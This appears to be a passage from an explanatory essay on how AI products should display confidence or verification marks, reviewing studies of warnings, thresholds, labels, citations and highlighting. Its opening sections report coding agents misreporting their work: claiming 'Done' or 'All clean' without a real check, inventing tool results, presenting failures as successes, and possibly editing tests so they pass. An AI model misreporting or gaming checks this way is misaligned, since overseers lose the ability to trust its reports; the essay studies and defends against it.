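People often read a coding agent's report instead of following its work, so a check mark that isn't based on any measurement can easily mislead them. Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of them. The sessions came from developers who agreed to share their logs, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

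Many such claims appear beside genuine work. In one case from the same research, an agent ran 225 tests successfully, sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done." In another, an agent ran a tool that looks for errors in code, kept only this line of its output, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied," and reported "All clean." The line showed only that the tool had run, and a later check found an error.

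Gurram found that agents reported results without making any tool call in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The main cause was the software around the model. If a model wrote a tool request and a final answer with an invented result in the same piece of text, the software accepted the answer and ended the task without carrying out the request. Most of the models were from 2024 or earlier, and a different setup might prevent the error, but the error shows how a check mark can end up beside a test that the agent never ran.

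A status that an agent writes for itself may also carry no information. Advani studied four designs for agents that report "success" or "fail" when they finish, and two of the designs reported success every time, whatever the result. Among the customer-service agents in the same study, the share of failures that the agent presented as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The share was only 3% in telephone-company tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Outside checks may therefore reduce false reports of success, though only one group of tasks in the study included them.

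Agents' reports seem more reliable when they admit to problems. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared the agents' final reports with the record of their work. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which said the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a product could reasonably let an agent put a warning on its own work but not a check mark.

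### Letting the checking process set the mark

A stricter rule allows only the process that did the check to set the mark. If a mark means "tests passed", the program that runs the tests should set it, and nothing the agent writes should be able to change it.

In one method, described by Basu, separate software runs each tool the model requests and makes a receipt. The receipt records the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and codes that identify the input and output. The software signs it with a secret key the model does not have. A checking program then compares the model's claims with the receipts. If the model reports finding five emails and the receipt shows three, the program detects the mismatch. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) follows the same principle and provides no way to sign text the model wrote.

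In Basu's tests, the system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts, and it took less than 15 milliseconds per response. Responses it labelled "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time. But Basu inserted the errors into otherwise correct responses, and errors that models make on their own may be harder to catch.

The rule would have prevented the "All clean" report if the mark had used the tool's actual verdict. It cannot prevent errors introduced before the check. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested signed records that agents pass to one another. The system rejected all 171 records that the researchers had altered after signing, but accepted all 129 that already contained an error when the agent signed them. A receipt for the labetalol leaflet would likewise prove only that the page gave 500 mg.

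The agent must also be unable to interfere with the check. Gao reports a case in which an agent's change to Django broke the program that ran the tests. Neither test produced a result, but the agent still claimed a fix. A mark set by the test program would have avoided the false claim only if the program did not count a missing result as a pass. An agent that can edit the tests, or the code that runs them, can also turn a failure into a pass without setting the mark directly.

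Even an accurate mark can end up on output that the check didn't cover. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported its new version of a program as "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check of the previous version. A mark should therefore be tied to one version of the output and disappear when the output changes. It also has to stay with a claim that is copied or summarised. *silence is endorsement*, a study of how AI agents hand work to each other, describes how an agent summarising a claim can drop a label such as "(UNVERIFIED)" but keep the claim. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) reports a related fault in the coding agent Claude Code, whose summaries of long sessions recorded partial output as confirmed results even though the commands had timed out. Storing the mark separately from the text, with a link to the original check, would make both errors less likely.

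The rule is harder to apply to confidence scores, because a model produces a score of 95% without checking the answer. The designer has to check in advance by collecting answers of the same kind, finding out which were right, and measuring how often those scored at 95% were correct. The interface can then use that record to choose the mark for each score the model produces.

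## Setting thresholds and the number of levels

Even with a sound confidence score, a designer has to choose the threshold below which a warning replaces the check mark, and decide whether two levels are enough. Both choices depend on how often each mark is wrong and how much its mistakes harm the people who use the answers.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong. A checking program puts a warning on 70 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones, and a check mark on the rest.

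| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check mark | 810 | 30 | 840 | 3.6% |
| Warning | 90 | 70 | 160 | 44% |

The 30 wrong answers with a check mark are false reassurances, and the 90 right answers with a warning are false warnings. Alarm researchers call the chance that a signal is correct its "predictive value" (for example, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014, *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*). The warning's predictive value is 44%, because 70 of the 160 answers with a warning are wrong. The check mark's predictive value is 96.4%, because 810 of the 840 answers with a check mark are right. More than half of the warnings are on right answers, even though the program flags only one right answer in ten.

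### Moving the threshold

If the designer makes the check mark harder to get, false reassurances fall and false warnings rise. Making it easier to get has the opposite effect. The table shows the same checking program at three thresholds:

| Threshold | False reassurances | False warnings | Warned answers that are wrong | Check-marked answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few warnings | 50 | 32 | 61% | 94.6% |
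| Original | 30 | 90 | 44% | 96.4% |
| Many warnings | 10 | 270 | 25% | 98.4% |

The figures for the two new thresholds come from signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty. The theory assumes that the program finds some amount of evidence against every answer. Wrong answers tend to have more of it than right ones, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold leaves some answers on the wrong side. In the simplest version each group forms a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width. The distance between their centres, *d′*, measures how well the program discriminates between right and wrong answers:

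*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of wrong answers that get a warning, *F* is the share of right answers that get one, and *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. In the example, *H* is 0.7 and *F* is 0.1, so *d′* is 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8, as it is in all three rows of the table. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other, so the designer needs a better measurement to reduce both.

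The theory also applies to the people who read the marks, since each needs a certain amount of evidence before rejecting an answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of AI advice usually measure accuracy and agreement with the AI, and that these measures can't show whether the interface has changed how much evidence people need.

Predictive values also depend on how common errors are. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of an airport alarm that is correct for 95% of bags with a threat and 95% of bags without one. If 1% of bags contain a threat, then among 10,000 bags the alarm catches 95 of the 100 threats but also goes off for 495 of the 9,900 harmless bags, so only 16% of its alarms are true. Similarly, a smaller share of an AI product's warnings would be correct if its model made fewer errors. A predictive value measured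 on houseplant questions could be badly wrong for drug doses, even if the program tells right answers from wrong ones equally well on both.

### When an answer is worth checking

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *k* the cost of checking it and *L* the cost of acting on an error. A person who accepts the answer without checking faces an average cost of *pL*. If a check always finds the error, a person who checks pays *k* and nothing more. Checking is therefore worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *k*, or:

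*p* > *k* / *L*

Suppose acting on a wrong answer about a houseplant is 20 times as bad as having to look the answer up. The person should then check any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. In the example, answers with a warning icon are wrong 44% of the time, so the person should check them. Answers with a check mark are wrong only 3.6% of the time, so the person can accept them.

If an error is 50 times worse than having to verify an answer, the acceptable error rate falls to 2%. The person should then verify even the check-marked answers, so the mark no longer saves work. An overdose of labetalol would be far more than 50 times worse. One mark therefore can't suit users who face different stakes.

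The next table shows the total loss from 1,000 answers, measured in checks, for users at three levels of stakes. Users who follow the marks check every answer with a warning icon and accept every answer with a check mark.

| What the user does | An error costs 5 checks | An error costs 20 checks | An error costs 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the marks, few warnings | 332 | 1,082 | 2,582 |
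| Follows the marks, original threshold | 310 | 760 | 1,660 |
| Follows the marks, many warnings | 410 | 560 | 860 |
| Checks everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepts everything | 500 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

If an error is as bad for a user as doing 50 checks, that user does better under the original threshold by checking every answer than by following the marks. The stricter threshold, which produces many warnings, makes the marks useful to this user but creates needless work for the user with the lowest stakes.

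In the middle column, a user for whom one error is as bad as doing 20 checks can reasonably accept the original check marks, but would do better with the stricter threshold. The 3.6% error rate is an average across all check-marked answers, and those that only just passed the original threshold are wrong about 18% of the time, far above this user's 5% limit. If the confidence score is well calibrated, the designer can apply the rule to each answer separately and, for these users, give a check mark only to answers that score at least 0.95.

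Signal detection theory gives the same result in a more general form, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies to people looking for errors in AI-assisted work. With the costs used here, the best threshold is the point where the evidence is β times as common among wrong answers as among right ones:

β = (right answers / wrong answers) × *k* / (*L* − *k*)

A false warning leads to one unnecessary check, a loss of *k*. A false reassurance leads to a loss of *L* when a warning would have limited it to *k*, so the extra loss is *L* − *k*. With 900 right answers, 100 wrong ones and a *k*-to-*L* ratio of 1 to 20, the best β is 9 × 1/19, or about 0.47. The stricter threshold in the table has a β of about 0.50, which is close to the best choice for these users. The original threshold has a β of about 2, which suits someone for whom an error is five or six times as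 bad as a check.

Checks sometimes miss errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of workers who hand tasks to AI, accounts for this by giving each check a probability of finding the error. If a check finds a share *q* of errors, it is worth making when *p* > *k* / (*qL*). For example, if *k* is one-twentieth of *L*, a check that finds half of the errors is worth making only when the chance of error is above 10%, compared with 5% for a check that finds them all.

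At very high stakes, an unreliable check may not be worth making. If people check the 160 answers with warnings and find half of the 70 errors, 125 answers pass, and 35 of those (28%) are still wrong. That error rate is too high for drug doses. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns AI agents that act on stored information, finds that the value of checking can rise with the stakes and then fall sharply, because not acting becomes the best choice. A warning on a drug dose may therefore need to direct people to a pharmacist, since a second web search could easily repeat the error.

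A product could let users with different stakes choose their own thresholds. Meyer and Sheridan argue in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* that this control helps only if users have the relevant information and can adjust the setting correctly. In an experiment in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, no group of participants chose the best threshold for a fault alarm, though those who knew the alarm's predictive values came closest. It is probably safer for the designer to set a stricter threshold for topics such as medicine than to expect patients to find the right one.

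### Heeding warnings and relaxing without them

People can respond to a warning system by heeding warnings when they appear and by relaxing when there are none. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* separated these two responses, which an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had suggested might be distinct. In principle, how much people heed warnings should depend only on how often warnings are right, and how much they relax only on how often the absence of a warning is right. For AI marks, relaxing means accepting a check-marked answer without looking it up.

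Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested whether the two responses are separate. They asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. Before each grid, a red cue predicted that the digit was there or a green cue predicted that it was not. The researchers varied how often one colour was right while keeping the other right 90% of the time. They then measured how much each cue changed the amount of evidence people needed before reporting the digit.

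Students heeded the red cue about equally whether the green one was right 75% or 95% of the time. But green made them relax only when red was right 95% of the time, not when it was right 75% of the time, although green was just as accurate in both groups. If AI users behave the same way, a product with many false warnings could also lose the benefit of its check marks.

Other evidence is less worrying. Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that false alarms stopped people from relaxing when an alarm system showed a green light. Their participants did two or three tasks at once, which may have left them less time to doubt the green light.

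What people know about a system also affects how much they relax. Du and colleagues asked 60 people to keep a drifting circle on target and to spot people in photos from simulated drones. A detector gave an alert when it found someone, and participants could switch screens to look for themselves. Each participant used two detectors, one that was right 74% of the time and one that was right 90% of the time. The researchers told one group these overall accuracies, a second group the predictive values, and a third group the share of threats the detector caught and the share of safe scenes it correctly left alone.

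| What people were told | Relaxed when there was no alert, 74% detector | Relaxed when there was no alert, 90% detector |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% |
| Overall accuracy | 47% | 80% |
| Shares of threats caught and safe scenes left alone | 38% | 60% |

The absence of an alert was correct 92% of the time with the weaker detector and 97% with the better one, so people who knew the predictive values behaved most sensibly. The third group had the lowest combined score on the two tasks because they spent too much time looking at safe scenes. What people knew did not significantly affect how often they accepted an alert without looking. All three groups checked many alerts, and some participants said they did so because the circle task was boring.

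For an AI product, "96% of answers with this mark are right" is likely to be more useful than "our checker catches 70% of errors". A reader can't work out from the second statement how far to trust the answer on the screen, even though it may sound more like a measure of quality.

### The cry-wolf effect

People who see many false alarms may start to ignore alarms, including true ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Manzey and colleagues studied it in four experiments with 256 people, who ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered supplies while an alarm system flagged containers that might be faulty. The share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90% across groups.

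In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, people whose alarms were true 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them, while people whose alarms were true at least 70% of the time responded to nearly all. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. When most alarms are false and nobody can check them, ignoring them all leads to the fewest mistakes, but it is a bad policy if a missed fault does much more harm than a needless repair.

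The effect almost disappeared in the second experiment, when people could check an alarm in about eight seconds. Even those whose alarms were false nine times in ten checked nearly all of them. Lengthening a check to about 14 seconds in the third experiment changed little. The effect partly returned in the fourth, when the researchers added another task. Three of the 12 people with the least accurate alarms again ignored more than 90% of them.

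An AI user can often check an answer, so a warning that is right 44% of the time may still be effective if checking is quick and the user isn't too busy. The check must also be able to reveal the error. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (2020), 122 professional airport screeners searched simulated X-ray images with help from an alarm. They could look at each image themselves, but when only 30% of alarms were true, they ignored about half of the true alarms on objects that were hard to see. The study recommends giving people clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half of a system's alarms are true.

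### Two levels or more

A designer could reduce the number of weak warnings by adding a level between the check mark and the full warning. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for three levels. It considers an unreliable check of AI reasoning that uses few resources, followed if necessary by a reliable one that uses more. The best policy has two thresholds. It accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores and uses the reliable check on those in between. A middle mark therefore makes sense for someone who can accept an answer, reject it or look it up, but it adds little for someone who would look up every answer without a check mark.

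The most detailed evidence on how people use extra levels comes from research on older alarms. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, gave 44 students an alarm with two, three or four levels in a similar simulated plant, where 30 of 100 containers were faulty. Each alarm showed a green light for 32 containers and an alert for the other 68, and the versions differed only in how they divided the alerts. Participants knew how often each colour was right, but they could not check an alert before deciding whether to repair the container.

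| Alarm | Alert colour | Alerts | Share true | Alerts people responded to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

People made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four, because they made fewer needless repairs. Missing a faulty container is the more dangerous mistake, and they did not do that significantly less often. With three levels they ignored 40 yellow alerts, about 12 of which would have been true at a rate of 29%. An earlier experiment found the same pattern. People responded to 70% of alerts from a two-level alarm, but to 99% of red alerts and 31% of yellow ones from a three-level alarm. The extra level confined the cry-wolf effect to the weaker alerts.

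Wiczorek and colleagues offer another explanation for the success of the four-level alarm. Its users treated yellow almost like green and responded to most of the amber and red alerts, so they may have reduced the four levels to two. If so, the benefit came from a stricter threshold for alerts, and a two-level alarm with the same threshold might do as well. That alarm would have given 34 alerts, and people who responded to all of them would have caught about 23 of the 30 faulty containers, compared with roughly 20 for the four-level group. A designer who wants to add a middle mark should therefore also test a two-level version with a different threshold.

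Adding levels may also help only up to a point. *The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) tested three, four and five levels with 48 people. Four and five levels led to more correct decisions than three, but five was no better than four.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found no overall advantage for three alert levels over two. Student pilots kept a cursor on target while an alert warned them of possible collisions on a traffic display. In the first experiment, with 12 pilots, a middle "maybe" alert sped up their responses when the cursor was easy to control but slowed them when it was hard. In the second, the researchers lowered the alert threshold so that there were four false alerts for each possible collision missed. Pilots heeded the alerts less, but their accuracy and cursor control improved.

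That result seems to contradict the plant experiment, which favored fewer alerts. The results probably differ because the pilots could look at the traffic display and judge for themselves, whereas the plant workers had to accept or ignore each alert. A false warning does less damage when people can check it, as an AI user can with a good source close at hand. Users who have no practical way to check an answer are more like the plant workers.

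Whether extra levels help may also depend on how accurate the system is. In Zhou (2026), *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, students searched X-ray images of bags with help from a system that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The two-level version showed "Danger" or "Safe", and the four-level version added "Warning" and "Possible safe". With two levels, students got better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones as the system became more accurate. With four, they did best at 80% accuracy and worst at 90%, where their *d′*, a measure of this ability, was 1.87, although the system alone would have achieved 2.56.

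In Zhou's study, two-level alarms were significantly better than graded ones when the system was 90% accurate, but the difference was not significant at 70% or 80%. This supports Zhou's conclusion that two-level alarms suit more accurate systems, but not that graded alarms suit less accurate ones. Each accuracy group had only six people, so even the result at 90% needs repeating.

Extra levels might matter less in an accurate system, perhaps partly because users would see the middle ones less often. With the alarm's design, the two middle messages would appear on 64 of every 100 bags at 70% accuracy, but on only 16 at 90%. A chatbot that is right nine times in ten might show a middle mark so rarely that users never learn what to do with it.

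## Choosing between a symbol, a label, a percentage, words and sources

A designer with a sound measurement and a threshold still has to decide how to show the result. Suppose the chatbot's answer about labetalol has an 85% chance of being right, according to a well-calibrated score. The product could show this as a symbol, a label or a percentage, or express it in the wording of the answer. It could also link to sources or highlight the part that is in doubt.

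| Form | Example | What the reader gets | What is missing | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | A check mark | A verdict at a glance | The chance of error and the basis for the verdict | The answer is definitely right |
| Label | "High confidence" | A rough level | The chance of error | The system has verified the answer |
| Percentage | "85%" | The size of the chance | Whether 85% is good enough | 85% of the text is accurate |
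| Wording | "I'm fairly sure that…" | A rough level, tied to one claim | The chance of error | It's just a manner of speaking |
| Source link | A small number after a sentence | A place to check | Whether the page supports the sentence | The page confirms the sentence |
| Highlight | Orange behind "100 mg" | The location of the doubt | The standing of the other text | Everything else is right |

A percentage lets a gardener accept a 15% chance of error and a patient refuse it. With a symbol or a label, the designer sets the threshold for both of them, and designers disagree about what it should be. Warren and colleagues used 85% as their example of high confidence, while Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted anything below 90% as low.

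### Labels, percentages and source icons compared

The experiment by Warren and colleagues compared several of these forms directly. Each of the 5,151 participants looked at one screenshot of a chat for at least 30 seconds. The answer came with one of six displays:

| Display | High-confidence version | Low-confidence version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None |
| Label under the answer | High confidence | Low confidence |
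| Label in a more prominent bubble | High confidence | Low confidence |
| Percentage | 85% | 30% |
| Source icons | None | None |
| Source icons and wording (for labetalol) | "The widely accepted oral dosage recommendation" | "not all the sources I checked agree" |

The only icons stood for sources, so the experiment can't show how bare status icons perform.

The choice of display made little difference. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found no significant difference between any two of the six displays in how accurate people thought the answer was. People trusted the chatbot more with a label than with a percentage, by about an eighth of a standard deviation, and source icons had a similar lead over percentages. Most of the people the researchers had interviewed preferred percentages, so a designer who asked users what they wanted might have chosen the least trusted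 display.

The extra trust in this experiment doesn't make labels better. The researchers assigned confidence without regard to correctness, so that trust was misplaced about as often as it was deserved.

The results allow a rough estimate of what an accurate display could achieve. Showing high confidence and giving a correct answer each raised perceived accuracy by about 0.15 points on the five-point scale, and the two effects did not interact significantly. If the effects add up, a display that was always right would widen the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers from 0.15 to about 0.3 points, while one that was always wrong would close it. Even the wider gap is only about a third of a standard deviation, so many people would still rate a wrong answer highly.

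People rated the answers about labetalol as less accurate than the others. The researchers suggest that confidence displays were also less effective for medical questions, but they found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level when they analyzed perceived accuracy.

Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again. The differences between displays disappeared, and correctness had an effect on trust of almost two standard deviations. People need marks only when they don't already know whether an answer is right, so this result doesn't count against using them.

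Trust fell further, on average, among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41 points). Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error harshly and that products should therefore lean towards caution. But the people who saw high confidence began with more trust, so their trust had further to fall. Caution also has a drawback, since people solving logic puzzles in a study by Fregosi and colleagues often rejected correct advice labelled low-confidence.

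Participants in the experiment didn't have to act on an answer or decide whether to look it up, so it measured their opinions rather than their reliance on the answers. They also saw only one screenshot each, so they couldn't learn whether the display was dependable.

### Percentages in medical decisions

Rezaeian and colleagues asked 28 American clinicians, most of them radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images with help from an AI system that was 81% accurate. The clinicians first saw only its suggestions and later saw a percentage for each possible diagnosis. When they saw percentages below 90%, they trusted the system less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide than when they saw no percentage.

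Contrary to the paper's abstract, scores of 90% or more did not significantly raise trust. The clinicians were 1.5 percentage points less accurate with these high scores, which the researchers attribute to over-reliance. The percentages may therefore have worked better as warnings than as reassurance. But everyone saw the suggestions without percentages first, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the changes.

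A display can also improve people's decisions without increasing their trust. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people planned meals for diabetes with an AI system. One group of 18 could compare the system's confidence with their own. Their decisions became significantly more accurate, but their trust in the system did not change significantly. They had already answered each question twice before they saw the confidence levels, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a display by how much people trust it.

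### Symbols against numbers and letters

The best evidence in favour of symbols comes from medical guidelines, which grade how strongly they recommend a treatment and how good the evidence for it is. *Symbols were superior to numbers for presenting strength of recommendations* (Akl, Maroun and colleagues, 2007) tested ways of showing these grades on 84 people at a community health education programme. For the strength of a recommendation, 74% understood the symbols and 14% understood the numbers.

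The numbers in such schemes are grades, such as 1 or 2, and readers have to guess whether 1 is the best or the worst. The trial therefore shows that a symbol can be easier to understand than an arbitrary code, but not that it is easier to understand than a percentage such as "85%". For the quality of the evidence, 91% of participants understood the symbols and 95% understood the letters, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants found the letters easier, perhaps because they knew them from school. *Patient and public attitudes to and awareness of clinical practice guidelines*, a systematic review, rates the trial's quality as "fair".

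Later experience with symbols has been mixed. GIN's *Communicating the strength of a recommendation in patient-directed knowledge tools*, advice from an international network of guideline organisations, describes tests by the Scottish guideline body SIGN. Parents who read a SIGN booklet on autism found its thumbs-up, tick and question-mark symbols clear, but they disliked the question mark, which meant there was not enough evidence, and could not see why a guideline would include it. Readers of later booklets found it confusing to have many different symbols, and SIGN cut the number to two. People might also dislike a question mark that means "we could not check this" in an AI product, even if they understand it.

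Patients in China had more trouble with similar icons. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 patients and nine clinicians in Beijing and Shenzhen for *Perceptions and Attitudes of People With Cancer and Diabetes Towards Patient Guidelines*. The interviewees found the thumb, tick and question mark hard to understand or easy to misread. One patient thought a strong recommendation meant the illness was severe. Some of this confusion probably came from the idea of a "strong recommendation", which better icons would not fix.

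Abstract shapes can fail even with experts. *Clinical practice guideline recommendation summaries for pediatric oncology health care professionals* tested a filled circle for strong recommendations and a faded one for weak ones. Most of the professionals interviewed thought the circles looked like bullet points or found them confusing or unnecessary, so the circles were dropped. A coloured dot beside an AI answer could have the same problem.

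Adding words to an icon may not change people's trust. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) studied marks that show where an image or video came from. Some designs had only an icon that changed colour, while others also gave the icon's state in words. The researchers found no significant differences between the designs in trust or perceived accuracy, and a borderline difference in how well people felt they understood the marks. GIN still recommends combining symbols with words and giving the reason for a grade. This is sensible advice for an AI product, because words can specify what was checked when a symbol leaves that unclear.

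### Citations as status marks

People often treat a citation as a sign of quality without opening it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions through a website and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw either no citations, one per answer or five per answer. Each citation was a small number that showed its web address only when a participant hovered over it. For some participants, the addresses came from other people's questions and were unrelated to the answer.

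Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One citation raised trust about as much as five, which suggests that people were responding to its presence more than to the amount of support. They checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, even though hovering over a citation number counted as a check.

Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points after adjustment for participants' backgrounds. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, so only about 0.13 points higher than with no citations. The researchers conclude that even random citations raise trust, but a difference this small could be due to chance. They directly compared random citations with none only for answers whose citations people had checked, and found no significant difference.

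Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, provide stronger evidence. They showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines. Reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. It did not matter whether the links were valid, broken or invented.

A citation marker can therefore reassure people much as a check mark does, even if the designer meant it only as a place to look. The cited page may not support the answer. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and a Google search then found pages that resembled it. These became the "relevant" citations, although nobody established that they supported the answer. A product that adds links in this way should label them "related pages", and its designers should include the links when they test what people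 think its marks mean.

A link is still more useful than a bare check mark if the reader opens it. A reader of the labetalol leaflet who compared two independent sources might catch the mistyped dose. Several people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to see the relevant excerpt beside the claim, which would make checking quicker.

### Uncertainty in words

A product can also express doubt in the text of the answer. In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that this phrase reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal phrase about "an uncertainty" was less effective. A small change in wording may therefore affect how much people rely on an answer, even when the information is the same.

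Words can express doubt about a single claim, so a chatbot could state the starting dose of labetalol plainly and hedge only the daily maximum. But people understand the same words differently. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that the meaning of a word like "probably" depends heavily on context. Experts can misinterpret such wording too. *Evidence-informed language* describes a survey of medical students and specialists in German-speaking countries about phrases for the strength of medical evidence. With some phrases, as few as half could correctly tell evidence from randomised trials apart from weaker evidence.

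Language models also tend to hedge poorly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which models sounded helpful and decisive at the expense of expressing doubt. In one case, from 2023, their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. In another, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. A chatbot that behaved this way with a frightened patient could leave out doubts the patient needed to hear.

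A model that chooses its own hedges is rating its own answers, which carries the same risk as letting a coding agent put a check mark on its own work. A safer design bases the hedge on a tested score. For example, the product could insert "I'm not sure, but" whenever the score falls below a threshold.

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that moderately confident wording led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than very confident or very doubtful wording. But using the same wording on every answer can't help people tell good answers from bad ones. General warnings have the same weakness. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about the risks of health chatbots lowered people's trust but did not change how confident they felt about deciding when to use one.

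### Highlighting doubtful passages

A highlight can direct a reader to the one number in a long answer that needs checking. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) reports an early test in which participants preferred a design that coloured every phrase by how factual it was. The researchers had written the answer and its scores by hand, so the test showed what people liked when the colours were accurate. Warren and colleagues cite a test by Bo and colleagues in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct answers.

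Newer results with real scores are less encouraging. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 Americans eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini, an older model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and a second saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw words shaded in red, with darker red for greater uncertainty, and a fourth saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

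| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |
| Diagram of reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 65% |

People who saw the shading, which was meant to draw attention to doubt, agreed with the AI more often overall than people who saw no display (73% against 67%). They agreed more with both right and wrong answers. None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right.

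The way confidence was measured may have been part of the problem. The shading was based on the probability of each word. In the answer about labetalol, "typically" might therefore turn red because "usually" would have fitted just as well, while a wrong dose to which the model assigned a high probability would stay white. The bar and the diagram showed the confidence stated in the model's output, so the experiment compared different measurements as well as different displays.

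*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring individual passages, warns that readers may assume text with no colour has been checked. The risk is greatest for false claims that a model repeats every time, since these can get low uncertainty scores.

Highlighting support for an answer has a similar effect to highlighting doubt about it. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had a model highlight the facts from a question that it used in its answer. The highlights helped people with limited time recognise right answers faster and more accurately, but also tended to make them believe wrong ones. A highlighted fact can be accurate even when the model draws the wrong conclusion from it.

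In Li and Aral's experiment, coloured highlights reduced trust in the answers. Some highlighted answers had only orange passages, which marked low confidence, and others also had green passages, which marked high confidence. The researchers conclude that showing confidence, whether high or low, reduces trust. But green never appeared without orange, so the orange passages may have caused the drop in both versions.

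These experiments suggest that it is better to highlight whole claims than single words, and to tell readers that a lack of colour doesn't mean approval. They used different measurements and questions, so they don't show that highlighting always fails.

### Colour vision, screen readers and culture

About one in twelve men and one in 200 women of northern European descent have trouble distinguishing some colours, most often reds and greens, so a green dot and an orange dot may look alike to them. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard, do not allow colour to be the only way of conveying information, so each mark also needs its own shape or text. Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, may announce an emoji as "check mark button" and usually skip background colours, so the designer has to write a text version of each mark, such as "dose matches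 linked page", and place it next to the claim it covers. Symbols can also mean different things in different countries. Teachers in Japan mark right answers with a circle and may use a check mark for a wrong one, so a Japanese patient could think the check mark beside the labetalol dose means the dose is wrong. Visible words next to the symbol would help all of these readers, provided that the company translates them and tests them again in each language.

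## Deciding how much reasoning to keep

A designer who adds a mark to an answer also has to decide whether it should replace the reasoning, appear beside it, or reveal it when clicked. The argument for replacing the reasoning rests on three claims: explanations lead people to accept both right and wrong answers, few people read them closely, and the reasoning shown may not be how the model reached its answer. If all three are true, the reasoning takes up space and makes people too confident, and a mark might serve them better.

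The argument also depends on people doing better with a mark than with reasoning, which few studies have tested directly. Villavicencio and colleagues tested both a single confidence score and a diagram of the reasoning steps, and neither significantly changed how many medical questions people got right. Most other studies compare answers with and without reasoning but include no mark, so they don't show what a mark would add.

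### Do explanations make people accept wrong answers?

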